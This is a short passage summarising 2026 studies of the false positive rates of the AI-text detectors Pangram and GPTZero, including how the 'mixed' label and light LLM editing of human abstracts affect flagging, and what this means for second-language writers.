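- *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.04% for Pangram 3.3, released in May 2026, and fewer errors on non-native English than in earlier versions.
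- *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low rates for both detectors when only the label "AI" counted. When the "mixed" label and low-confidence verdicts also counted, GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold, and Pangram's was much higher with "mixed" included.

How a user treats the "mixed" label could therefore affect a writer more than the choice between the two products does.

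These rates don't measure how often detectors flag human text that an LLM has lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which no chatbot could have written, and found no false positives. After an LLM lightly refined human abstracts of this kind, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%, though some of those may have contained LLM text before the refinement.

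Whether these count as errors depends on the definition of authorship. By Desai and colleagues' definition, the refined abstracts are AI prose, but a journal that permits language editing would treat the researcher as the author. Second-language writers have more reason to use such editing, so a detector with no bias against their unaided writing could still flag them more often.
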